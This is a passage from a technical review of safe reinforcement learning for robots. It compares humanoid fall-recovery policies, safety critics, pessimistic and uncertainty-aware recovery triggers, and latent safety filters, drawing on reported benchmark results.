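He et al. compared their learned policy, HumanUP, with Unitree's commercial controller, which replays a fixed, symmetrical movement and works only from a face-up position. Unitree's controller worked well on firm, flat concrete, but the robot's arms could get stuck between bumps on bricks and stone tiles, and the robot failed to squat on a grassy slope and slipped on snow. HumanUP also sometimes failed on the slope, where the robot placed its feet badly, and on the snow.

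The learned policy took about 6 seconds to stand, compared with 11 for Unitree's controller. It also kept the arm motors cooler, because it relied more on the stronger leg motors.

From a face-down position, a robot using HumanUP has to roll over and then get up. If the two steps are independent, the rates in the table give a combined success rate of about 77%. The surfaces ranged from concrete to snow, so this average would not predict the success rate on any one of them.

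HoST succeeded in all 20 of its trials, five each on flat ground, a platform, a wall and a slope of about 10 degrees. Its failure rate could still be as high as 14%, and its trials were probably easier than the other humanoid system's. Huang's group did not test Unitree's controller, so the two systems have no common baseline. A version of HoST without a penalty on jerky responses succeeded in 11 of 20 trials and never on the slope.

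In tests of its limits, HoST stood up with an extra 10 kg in all three trials and with 12 kg in two of three. It also succeeded in all three trials when the motors randomly lost torque 15% of the time, but failed in all three at 20%. Outdoors, it sometimes hit surrounding objects while rising from a seat because it had no camera. Training on face-up and face-down poses together made the policy worse.

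### One policy from the push to standing

A separate get-up controller usually starts after the robot has come to rest, but the way the robot falls affects whether it can stand up afterwards. For example, a robot that puts a hand on a stair as it falls can both soften the landing and support itself. In *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids*, Azulay, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained one policy to keep the robot balanced, soften the impact of a fall and get the robot back up.

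The reference poses came from just nine recordings of people falling and getting up on flat ground, sampled at about five poses per second. To reuse a pose on stairs, the algorithm lifts it until no part of the body is below the surface. If one hand would be 15 cm inside a step and everything else is clear, the whole pose moves up by 15 cm. The reward compares the positions of body parts relative to the robot's base, so the lift itself isn't penalised. Other reward terms soften the landing by penalising sudden changes in momentum and force.

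A first policy learned with exact knowledge of the simulated ground, and a second learned to imitate it using a depth camera and the robot's joint and motion sensors. The second policy trained from unstable positions, so it tends to steady itself where the people in the recordings fell on purpose. Azulay and colleagues report that it worked on a real G1 on varied terrain without further training.

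*Test-Time Motion Steering for Perceptive Humanoid Fall Recovery* (2026) shows how a camera can help a humanoid robot get up near a wall. Without the camera, the robot turned and hit the wall. With depth images, it began to turn towards the wall, then changed direction and got up on the clear side. When it started face down on flat ground, the robot succeeded in all ten trials when it chose its own movement and in four out of five when the researchers told it which way to turn.

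The most informative 2026 trials separate falls the robot avoided from falls it recovered from. *ReLoco* (2026), which uses one policy for walking, running and getting up, reports 47 disturbances to a standing robot. The robot kept its feet in 5, fell and got up in 34, and the other 8 ended in a hardware-protection event. The success rate is 83% if those 8 events count as failures and 100% if they are excluded. In a subset of 30 trials, the robot took an average of 2.07 seconds to get up from its back, 2.81 from its side and 3.04 from its front.

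In all 20 walking and running trials that *ReLoco* counts as evaluable, the robot kept going or resumed its motion. Only four of these trials included a complete fall, so they are mostly evidence about balance.

Comparisons of speed are less reliable. *KungfuAthleteBot* (2026) reports the shortest recovery time among the methods it lists, but for one competing method the only published result was whether the robot stood up within 20 seconds, and no code had been released to test. Definitions of success also differ. He et al. require the head to be at least 1.1 metres high at the end of a simulated trial, while Huang et al. require the body to reach a set height and stay there until the end. *ROOF* (2026), which studies robots that have to get up from under a plate, requires the robot to stand within 20 seconds and then stay up for 3 seconds. Its simulated tests, run without pushes or sensor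 noise, include plates that weigh up to 18 kg and are larger than any in training.

### What triggers the recovery

Most of these systems don't need to learn where danger begins. In the main HumanUP and HoST trials, the robot started on the ground or leaning against something, so there was no moment of danger to detect. *ReLoco* uses one policy for everything, so there is no handover. In tests, Azulay and colleagues used a posture rule, switching on their policy when the robot had tilted by 20 degrees.

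A posture rule is easy to check and needs no recorded violations, but it can't distinguish a robot that is tilted 20 degrees and toppling from one at the same tilt that is swinging back upright. A safety critic that receives the robot's velocity as well as its posture could tell them apart.

Lee's selector comes closest to a learned recovery zone. Its inputs include the robot's speed, its joint positions, the walking command and the behaviour it chose last. It learned by minimising penalties for tilt, low height, power use and poor tracking of the command, but it has no violation signal, risk estimate or threshold.

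Before training the selector, Lee and colleagues wrote switching rules by hand, based mainly on the robot's tilt. The rules worked well enough for use in the field, but sometimes made the robot try to stand up while its legs were badly placed, and it fell. The researchers chose not to measure the rules' success rate, because they could have changed the result by including more of the awkward cases. They therefore did not quantify the benefit of learning when to switch.

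The trials do support the claim that a policy trained entirely on simulated failures can bring a real robot back from a wide range of bad states, including some that its designers did not anticipate. Recovery RL's recovery policy, which learned mostly from staged violations, often failed on Object Extraction.

A get-up policy can sometimes prevent a fall too. Huang's robot regained its balance after strong pushes without going all the way down, and kept its footing on a slippery 15-degree slope. These results don't show that such a policy would protect a robot while it learns to walk. With recovery policies that act before the fall, Daneshmand and colleagues measured fewer falls in simulation, where the designers set the safe region by hand. Daneshmand and colleagues also describe 2022 work by Yang and colleagues, who applied an approach similar to Recovery RL's to legged walking, with extra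 terms in the reward.

### Getting up as a reset

A simulator can reset a fallen robot to standing instantly, but a physical robot has to be stood up after every fall, and a get-up policy can do much of that work. This task is easier than that of the reset policy that Eysenbach's group trained, which had to return the robot to a state like its starting one. A robot that only has to stand up can continue from wherever it fell, although it may eventually reach a wall or the edge of the test area.

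The saving depends on how often the robot falls. In simulation, PPO alone fell 17,458 times per training run on the four-legged Go1. If a real robot took 5 seconds to get up each time, the longest ANYmal took, it would spend about 24 hours getting up, on top of 44 hours of practice. If 3% of its attempts failed, a person would still have to help about 520 times. With SafeExplorer's 830 falls, the robot would spend a little over an hour getting up and need help about 25 times. These figures combine data from two different robots, so they are only a rough guide, but they show that preventing falls remains worthwhile even when the robot gets up reliably.

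Even if a robot can get up, the learning algorithm has to count the fall as a failure. If the episode continued after the robot stood up and the fall carried no penalty, a running policy could learn to accept a fall every few minutes in exchange for more speed. The penalty should reflect more than the lost time, because a falling robot can break its own hardware, damage property or injure a bystander, as Daneshmand and colleagues point out.

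## What happens when the recovery zone is wrong

The boundary of the recovery zone matters much more when a robot can't undo a failure, such as a gripper toppling a stack of blocks, than when it can, such as a robot getting up after a fall. If the zone is too small, the recovery policy takes over late or not at all. If it is too large, the recovery policy blocks safe actions that the task requires. Even when the boundary is right, the recovery policy can still fail to get the robot out of the zone.

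### Missed dangers and failed recoveries

The table gives Thananjeyan and colleagues' full breakdown of violations, showing the average share that happened while the recovery policy was in control. A high share suggests a weak recovery policy, and a low share suggests a weak critic.

| Task | Directly trained recovery policy | Planned recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | no figure | no figure |
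| Navigation 2 | no figure | 100% |
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Image Maze | 72% | 58% |
| Object Extraction | 95% | 98% |
| Object Extraction, moving obstacle | 55% | 27% |
| Surgical robot | 0% | not run |

The table's navigation entries conflict with its caption. According to the caption, Recovery RL never violated the constraint on Navigation 2, but the table gives a share of 100% for the planning version there. The caption also describes a few violations on Navigation 1, none while the recovery policy was in control, but the table has no figure there. Swapping the two columns would fix the first conflict but not the second. Violations were rare on both tasks, so the error hardly affects the other results, but the claim of no violations on Navigation 2 may not hold for the planning version.

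The high share on Object Extraction may partly reflect late alarms, which count against the recovery policy. For the directly trained policy, an exact critic would give four steps of warning before a violation that was sure to happen. If the network's estimates were half the correct values, the warning would shrink to two steps, which may be too few to steady a tilting block. To tell late alarms from a poor recovery policy, researchers could reset a simulator to the moment of takeover and try many other action sequences. If any of them kept the blocks upright, the recovery policy was at fault; otherwise, the alarm probably came too late.

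The surgical robot had the opposite problem. With its settings, the correct risk estimate one step before an unavoidable collision is 0.55, and the recovery policy takes over when the estimate exceeds 0.05. A critic that misses such a collision must therefore have underestimated the risk by a factor of at least 11. Raising an alarm slightly earlier would not correct an error that large.

The moving-obstacle figures are harder to interpret because each share depends on both faults. If the critic misses 100 dangers and the recovery policy fails in another 122 cases, 55% of the failures happen under the recovery policy's control. If a better recovery policy fails in only 37 cases, that share falls to 27%, although the critic is no worse. The planner's lower share may therefore mean that it recovered more often. Checking this would require the number of missed dangers, but the breakdown gives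 only shares.

Thananjeyan and colleagues think a critic that detects danger could be useful even when the recovery policy can't escape it, because the robot could call a human supervisor. But at ten decisions per second, four steps of warning last 0.4 seconds. Few people could respond that quickly, so the robot would also need a safe way to stop and wait.

Late alarms also appear in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025), which pairs a goal-reaching policy with a pretrained safety policy. On a task in which a cart balances a pole, every failure happened with the safety policy already in control, and the researchers concluded that it had taken over too late. In a typical failure, the networks that estimate safety gave widely different estimates before the mistake. The number of mistakes also depended heavily on pretraining. One safety policy led to no mistakes in three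 training runs, while the worst led to more than 25. The researchers chose not to address the failures with stricter thresholds, because the agent would have explored less.

### When the zone covers safe ground

Suppose the critic assigns a high risk to every push within five steps of a wall, whatever the direction of the push. The recovery zone then covers any corridor up to ten steps wide, because no point in such a corridor is more than five steps from a wall. If the goal is at the far end of the corridor, the recovery policy turns the dot back at the entrance every time.

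An exact critic would avoid this because it would assign a lower risk to a push along the corridor than to a push into the wall. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that a critic loses that distinction if its risk discount γ_risk is too high. With a threshold of 0.2, raising γ_risk from 0.65 to 0.95 extends the warning before an inevitable collision from 3 steps to 31. The boundary also becomes less precise. An error of 0.05 in the critic's estimate moves it by at most one step at 0.65, but by four or five at 0.95, because the correct values change so little from one step to the next.

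A zone that is too large also tends to stay that way, because the robot never enters the corridor and so never records a safe trip through it. When the zone is too small, the robot collides, and the critic can learn from the collision. Zhang and colleagues made this criticism of Recovery RL. Updating the critic during practice doesn't solve the problem, because the new data come only from places the critic already allows.

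The table shows how much control the learned zones took when Zhang and colleagues attached pretrained safeguards to finished task policies.

| Task | Steps under recovery: Recovery RL | Steps under recovery: DEA-RRL | Reward: Recovery RL | Reward: DEA-RRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StaticEnv | 42% | 1% | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| DynamicEnv | 67% | 24% | 1.9 | 18.8 |
| PointGoal1 | 55% | 28% | 5.5 | 10.6 |
| CarGoal1 | 61% | 33% | 0.1 | 8.2 |
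| DoggoGoal1 | 99% | 78% | 0.8 | 13.3 |

On DoggoGoal1, Recovery RL's recovery policy was in control almost all the time, and the robot was safe but did almost nothing. A high intervention rate doesn't always ruin the reward, though. With DEA-RRL, the same robot earned a reward of 13.3 while the recovery policy was in control for 78% of steps.

More intervention didn't always make the robot safer. On PointGoal1, Recovery RL's safeguard controlled the robot for twice as many steps as DEA-RRL's, but violations still occurred in 12% of its test episodes, compared with none for DEA-RRL. If the recovery policy is weak, a larger zone gives it control more often without making it better at escaping danger.

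### Deliberately pessimistic critics

One remedy for missed dangers is to train the critic to overestimate risk. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, added a term to the usual training loss:

α × (average Q over recorded actions − average Q over the current policy's actions)

Here Q is the critic's estimate of the risk, and the weight α sets how pessimistic the estimates are. Minimising this term lowers the estimates for recorded actions and raises them for actions the policy would choose now. The estimates therefore rise most for actions that the policy favours but that rarely appear in the data. CPQ, the offline method described earlier, similarly raises the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions.

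The system has no recovery policy. Before each step, it draws up to 100 actions from the task policy and takes the least risky. It also lowers the threshold when the agent has been failing often:

ε = (1 − γ) × (χ − recent failures per episode)

χ is the failure rate that the designer permits. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.03 and a recent failure rate of 1%, the threshold is 0.0002. If the recent rate rises to 5%, the threshold becomes negative, so no action can qualify and the agent takes the least risky action at every step.

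Bharadhwaj and colleagues proved an upper limit on the failure probability after each policy update. With high probability, it is at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) × γ × ε_C/(1 − γ)²

ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, Δ is the critic's average overestimate, δ limits how much the policy may change in one update, and ε_C measures how much the new policy's actions can change the risk. A larger overestimate lowers the limit, which is the formal argument for pessimism. But the last term can be huge. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, it is about 1,400 × ε_C, and Δ has to be about 14 times ε_C just to cancel it. Without that much pessimism, the limit can easily exceed 1, which is no limit on a probability. With it, the critic may reject many safe actions.

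In simulation, the method reduced failures by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or higher reward. The tasks included navigating around traps, pushing a block without toppling it, and walking on four legs, with four random seeds each. One comparison method, which used an ensemble of critics as Eysenbach's group had, also eventually reached almost no failures, but later in training. The experiments did not include a comparison with Recovery RL.

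Pessimism didn't prevent early failures. Even with χ = 0, the agent failed quite often at first because the critic was still inaccurate. Bharadhwaj and colleagues started without recordings, so the agent could learn about failure only by failing. Average failures fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. A stricter limit reduced failures but slowed the agent's learning of the task.

### Taking over when the evidence is thin

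A pessimistic critic gives one number, which combines the estimated danger with a margin for ignorance. SEVI, by Shithil and Liu, keeps the two separate. Its critic converts each training target to a logit, the logarithm of the odds. It then treats that logit as a draw from a normal distribution with an unknown mean and variance. For each state and action, the network outputs four numbers:

- m is the best guess of the mean. Converting m back to a probability gives the estimated risk.
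- ν is the strength of the evidence for that guess.
- α and β describe the unknown variance.

The epistemic uncertainty is β / (ν(α − 1)). With β = 2 and α = 3, it is 1 if ν is 1 and 0.1 if ν is 10. When the task is plugging in a USB connector, the recovery policy takes over if the estimated risk reaches 0.65 or the uncertainty reaches 0.45. A movement with an estimated risk of 0.3 therefore goes ahead when ν is 10 but triggers a recovery when ν is 1.

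A network could output a high ν everywhere, so the training loss includes the penalty |z − m| × (2ν + α), where z is the target and m is the prediction. This penalizes confident mistakes more. If the prediction is off by 2 and α = 3, the penalty is 46 with ν = 10 and 10 with ν = 1. But ν is still a learned output, not a count of recordings, so it can also be wrong in unfamiliar situations. Shithil and Liu tested the uncertainty estimate by training the critic on 10%, 50% and 100% of 200 recordings from one region where USB insertion fails. The uncertainty on 50 other recordings fell as the training data grew.

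#### How accurate the critics were

Shithil and Liu tested the critics on complete attempts at three tasks. In Block Plucking, a simulated arm removes the middle block from a stack. In Transport Nut, it carries a nut to a peg, and in USB Insertion, a real arm plugs in a connector. For the shifted conditions, they changed the appearance or layout of the simulated scenes. In the real scene, they added distracting objects and moved cables.

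Balanced accuracy averages the share of unsafe attempts that the critic flags and the share of safe attempts that it does not flag. Random guessing scores 0.5. The standard critic, trained as in Srinivasan's method, outputs only a risk estimate, while the ensemble combines several separately trained critics.

| Task and conditions | Standard critic | Ensemble | SEVI, risk only | SEVI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
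| Block Plucking, familiar | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Block Plucking, shifted | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Transport Nut, familiar | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Transport Nut, shifted | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| USB Insertion, familiar | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| USB Insertion, shifted | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.74 |

On Transport Nut, the standard critic was close to chance even in familiar conditions, and it flagged only 23% of unsafe attempts, while SEVI flagged 66%. Shithil and Liu explain that the task can fail in several phases, from the grasp to the insertion. SEVI was the most accurate in every comparison, but under shifted conditions it still missed 52% of unsafe Transport Nut attempts and 43% of unsafe USB attempts.

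#### Unsafe events during training

In the training runs, the standard critic and both versions of SEVI used the same recovery policy, so any difference between them comes from the decision to take over. SERL, a system for training robots directly on hardware, had no recovery policy. Each cell gives the finished policy's success rate, followed by the average number of unsafe events during training.

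| Method | Block Plucking | Transport Nut | USB Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERL, no recovery | 67%, 270 | 52%, 450 | 71%, 56 |
| Standard critic | 75%, 220 | 61%, 358 | 68%, 35 |
| SEVI, risk only | 77%, 234 | 63%, 360 | 66%, 32 |
| SEVI | 81%, 154 | 67%, 310 | 83%, 15 |

Without the uncertainty trigger, SEVI did no better than the standard critic overall. It had slightly more unsafe events on the two simulated tasks and slightly fewer on the real one. The new way of training the critic therefore did not improve the risk estimates, and the gains came from intervening when there was little evidence.

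Uncertainty is also a poor trigger by itself. Shithil and Liu report that the rule combining risk and uncertainty had 31.1% fewer unsafe events across the three tasks than uncertainty alone. This implies about 695 events for uncertainty alone, compared with 626 for risk alone and 479 for both. A familiar but dangerous action has low uncertainty, so only the risk estimate can stop it.

Shithil and Liu tested the combined rule on a real robot arm with two recovery behaviours, one for collisions and one for getting stuck, and it roughly halved unsafe events with both. In one training session, the rule also intervened less often as the task policy improved, so it did not stop the robot from acting in unfamiliar states. By the end of that session, the arm succeeded 84% of the time and took 7.6 seconds per attempt, compared with 69% and 11.4 seconds with the standard critic.

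These results come from three hardware sessions per method. Changing both thresholds by 20% altered the success rates by less than 9 percentage points, but Shithil and Liu don't report the effect on unsafe events. They also acknowledge that early in training, control can switch back and forth repeatedly near danger, and that SEVI can't guarantee zero violations.

The recovery policy's reward depends only on the estimated risk, so when uncertainty triggers a takeover, only the human demonstrations can guide the arm back to familiar situations.

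### Steering away from the unfamiliar

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained the recovery policy itself to avoid unfamiliar situations. They built on the 2025 filter described earlier, which learns inside a world model, and showed how it can go wrong. A simulated car had to avoid a region that it never entered in the training data. When the world model simulated a drive into the region, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place, so the filter learned that driving there was harmless.

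To detect such predictions, Seo and colleagues train several networks to predict the world model's next code. Each outputs a range of possible codes. They measure uncertainty by subtracting the average spread of the individual predictions from the spread of all the predictions combined. If every network predicts the same wide range, the difference is zero, because the networks agree on how random the outcome is. If the networks predict different codes, the difference is large.

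They then treat any predicted step that is too uncertain as a failure, just like a collapsed tower. The filter learns to avoid both kinds of failure while escape is still possible. SEVI reacts when the proposed action is already poorly supported by data, whereas this filter also steers the robot away in advance from places where that would happen.

Seo and colleagues set the uncertainty threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method for choosing cutoffs from held-out data. They score each held-out recording by its highest uncertainty after excluding a chosen fraction of the most uncertain steps. With 99 recordings and a permitted error of 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. A new recording from the same source then has at least a 95% chance of staying below the threshold, apart from that fraction of steps. This limits false alarms in familiar conditions but not how many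 dangers the filter misses, which nobody can calibrate directly without examples of the unfamiliar failures.

In the car experiment, a threshold that was too loose was much worse than one that was too strict. At the original threshold, the filter correctly classified 93% of safe states and 95% of unsafe ones. With a looser threshold, 0.3 higher, it recognised only 43% of unsafe states. With a stricter one, 0.3 lower, it still recognised 96% of unsafe states but accepted only 85% of safe ones.

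They also tested the filter on a simulated arm that removes the middle block from a stack, with 1,000 random starting positions. Every filter protected the same trained task policy, which didn't learn during the test.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| World model without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Pessimistic loss (CQL) | 63% | 33% | 4% | 2% |
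| Pessimistic loss (COMBO) | 47% | 41% | 12% | 55% |
| Disagreement and randomness together | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| Disagreement only | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

CQL is the offline method that Bharadhwaj's group took their loss from, and COMBO is related to it. Neither beat the filter that ignored uncertainty, and COMBO overrode more than half the steps without reducing failures compared with no filter. This is evidence against using pessimism as a substitute for detecting unfamiliar situations, although it comes from one task and an adapted form of the loss.

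Seo and colleagues also tried the filter on a real arm playing Jenga. The training data were 720 recordings, 90 of which ended in failure. When they replayed the actions from 50 attempts that had collapsed the tower, fewer towers fell with the uncertainty-aware filter than with the one that ignored uncertainty. A person could also steer the arm through careful, safe movements without the filter interfering.

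The filter still assumes that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and that nothing unexpected disturbs it. The world model can also be wrong about familiar situations, and the networks may then all make the same false prediction.

### Checking a critic's numbers

Calibration measures how closely estimated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a critic estimates a 30% risk of a violation in each of 100 situations and 45 of them end in one, its estimates are too low by 15 percentage points. The expected calibration error averages these gaps over all confidence levels. On USB Insertion, Shithil and Liu report an error of 0.07 for SEVI and 0.38 for the ensemble in familiar conditions, and 0.09 for SEVI and 0.30 for the ensemble in shifted ones.

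The ensemble was much better at ranking than its calibration suggests, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.88 in familiar conditions, close to SEVI's 0.92. A switching rule depends mostly on good ranking, because a threshold set on held-out attempts can correct for estimates that are all too high or too low. Calibration matters more when the designer wants the threshold to represent a specific limit on risk, such as at most a 5% chance of damage.

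The critic in Recovery RL discounts future collisions, so a correct estimate can be far below 1 even when a collision is certain to happen. A calibration test would therefore be misleading unless it applied the same discount to the recorded outcomes.

The critic may also come to underestimate risk during training, because violations become a smaller share of the data as the task policy improves. On Object Extraction, a batch of 1,000 transitions would contain about 18 violations at first, and about three after 100,000 further safe transitions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) stores unsafe transitions separately and controls how many go into each batch, to keep the critic calibrated and reduce missed dangers.

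Oversampling violations to avoid missing dangers can make the critic overestimate risk. Suppose 10% of the transitions from a situation lead to a violation, but these make up 50% of the training samples for that situation. Without a correction, a critic that learns directly from outcomes would estimate the risk at 50%, and the recovery zone would be too large.

### What each remedy costs

Lowering the threshold or raising γ_risk needs no extra networks, but it expands the recovery zone in well-understood places as well as uncertain ones. A pessimistic loss adds caution mainly for less familiar actions, and the only addition to tune is the weight α. But it slows the agent's learning, and Bharadhwaj's agents still failed early on.

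Uncertainty estimates take longer to compute if they come from an ensemble. On the USB task, each decision took 8.2 milliseconds with an ensemble, 2.6 with SEVI and 2.4 with the standard critic. All three were fast enough, because the arm made ten decisions per second and so had 100 milliseconds for each. At 50 decisions per second, a common rate for walking robots, the limit is 20 milliseconds, and an ensemble would use a large part of it. SEVI's speed matters more there than on the USB task, where Shithil and Liu measured it on hardware.

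Human labour is probably the larger burden. SEVI needed 200 recovery demonstrations for the USB task, plus 50 successful and 50 failed attempts per task to set the thresholds. Seo's threshold needs no failed attempts beyond those in the training data, but the method requires a world model that can predict camera images accurately and an ensemble trained on top of it.

Neither method makes a recovery policy better at getting the robot out of danger. On a task like Object Extraction, where the critic had usually triggered recovery, they help only by triggering it earlier. The weak recovery policy on the simulated Ant would have needed better training regardless of the shape of its recovery zone.

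Whether preventing failures is worth leaving more attempts unfinished depends on how harmful a failure is. Compared with the filter that ignored uncertainty, Seo's filter had 10 fewer failures per 100 attempts and 7 more unfinished ones, so it is the better choice as long as an unfinished attempt is no worse than a toppled stack. Including randomness in the uncertainty measure would prevent 2 more failures but leave 20 more attempts unfinished. That is worthwhile only if a failure is at least ten times as bad as an unfinished attempt, as it might be if the arm were handling glass.
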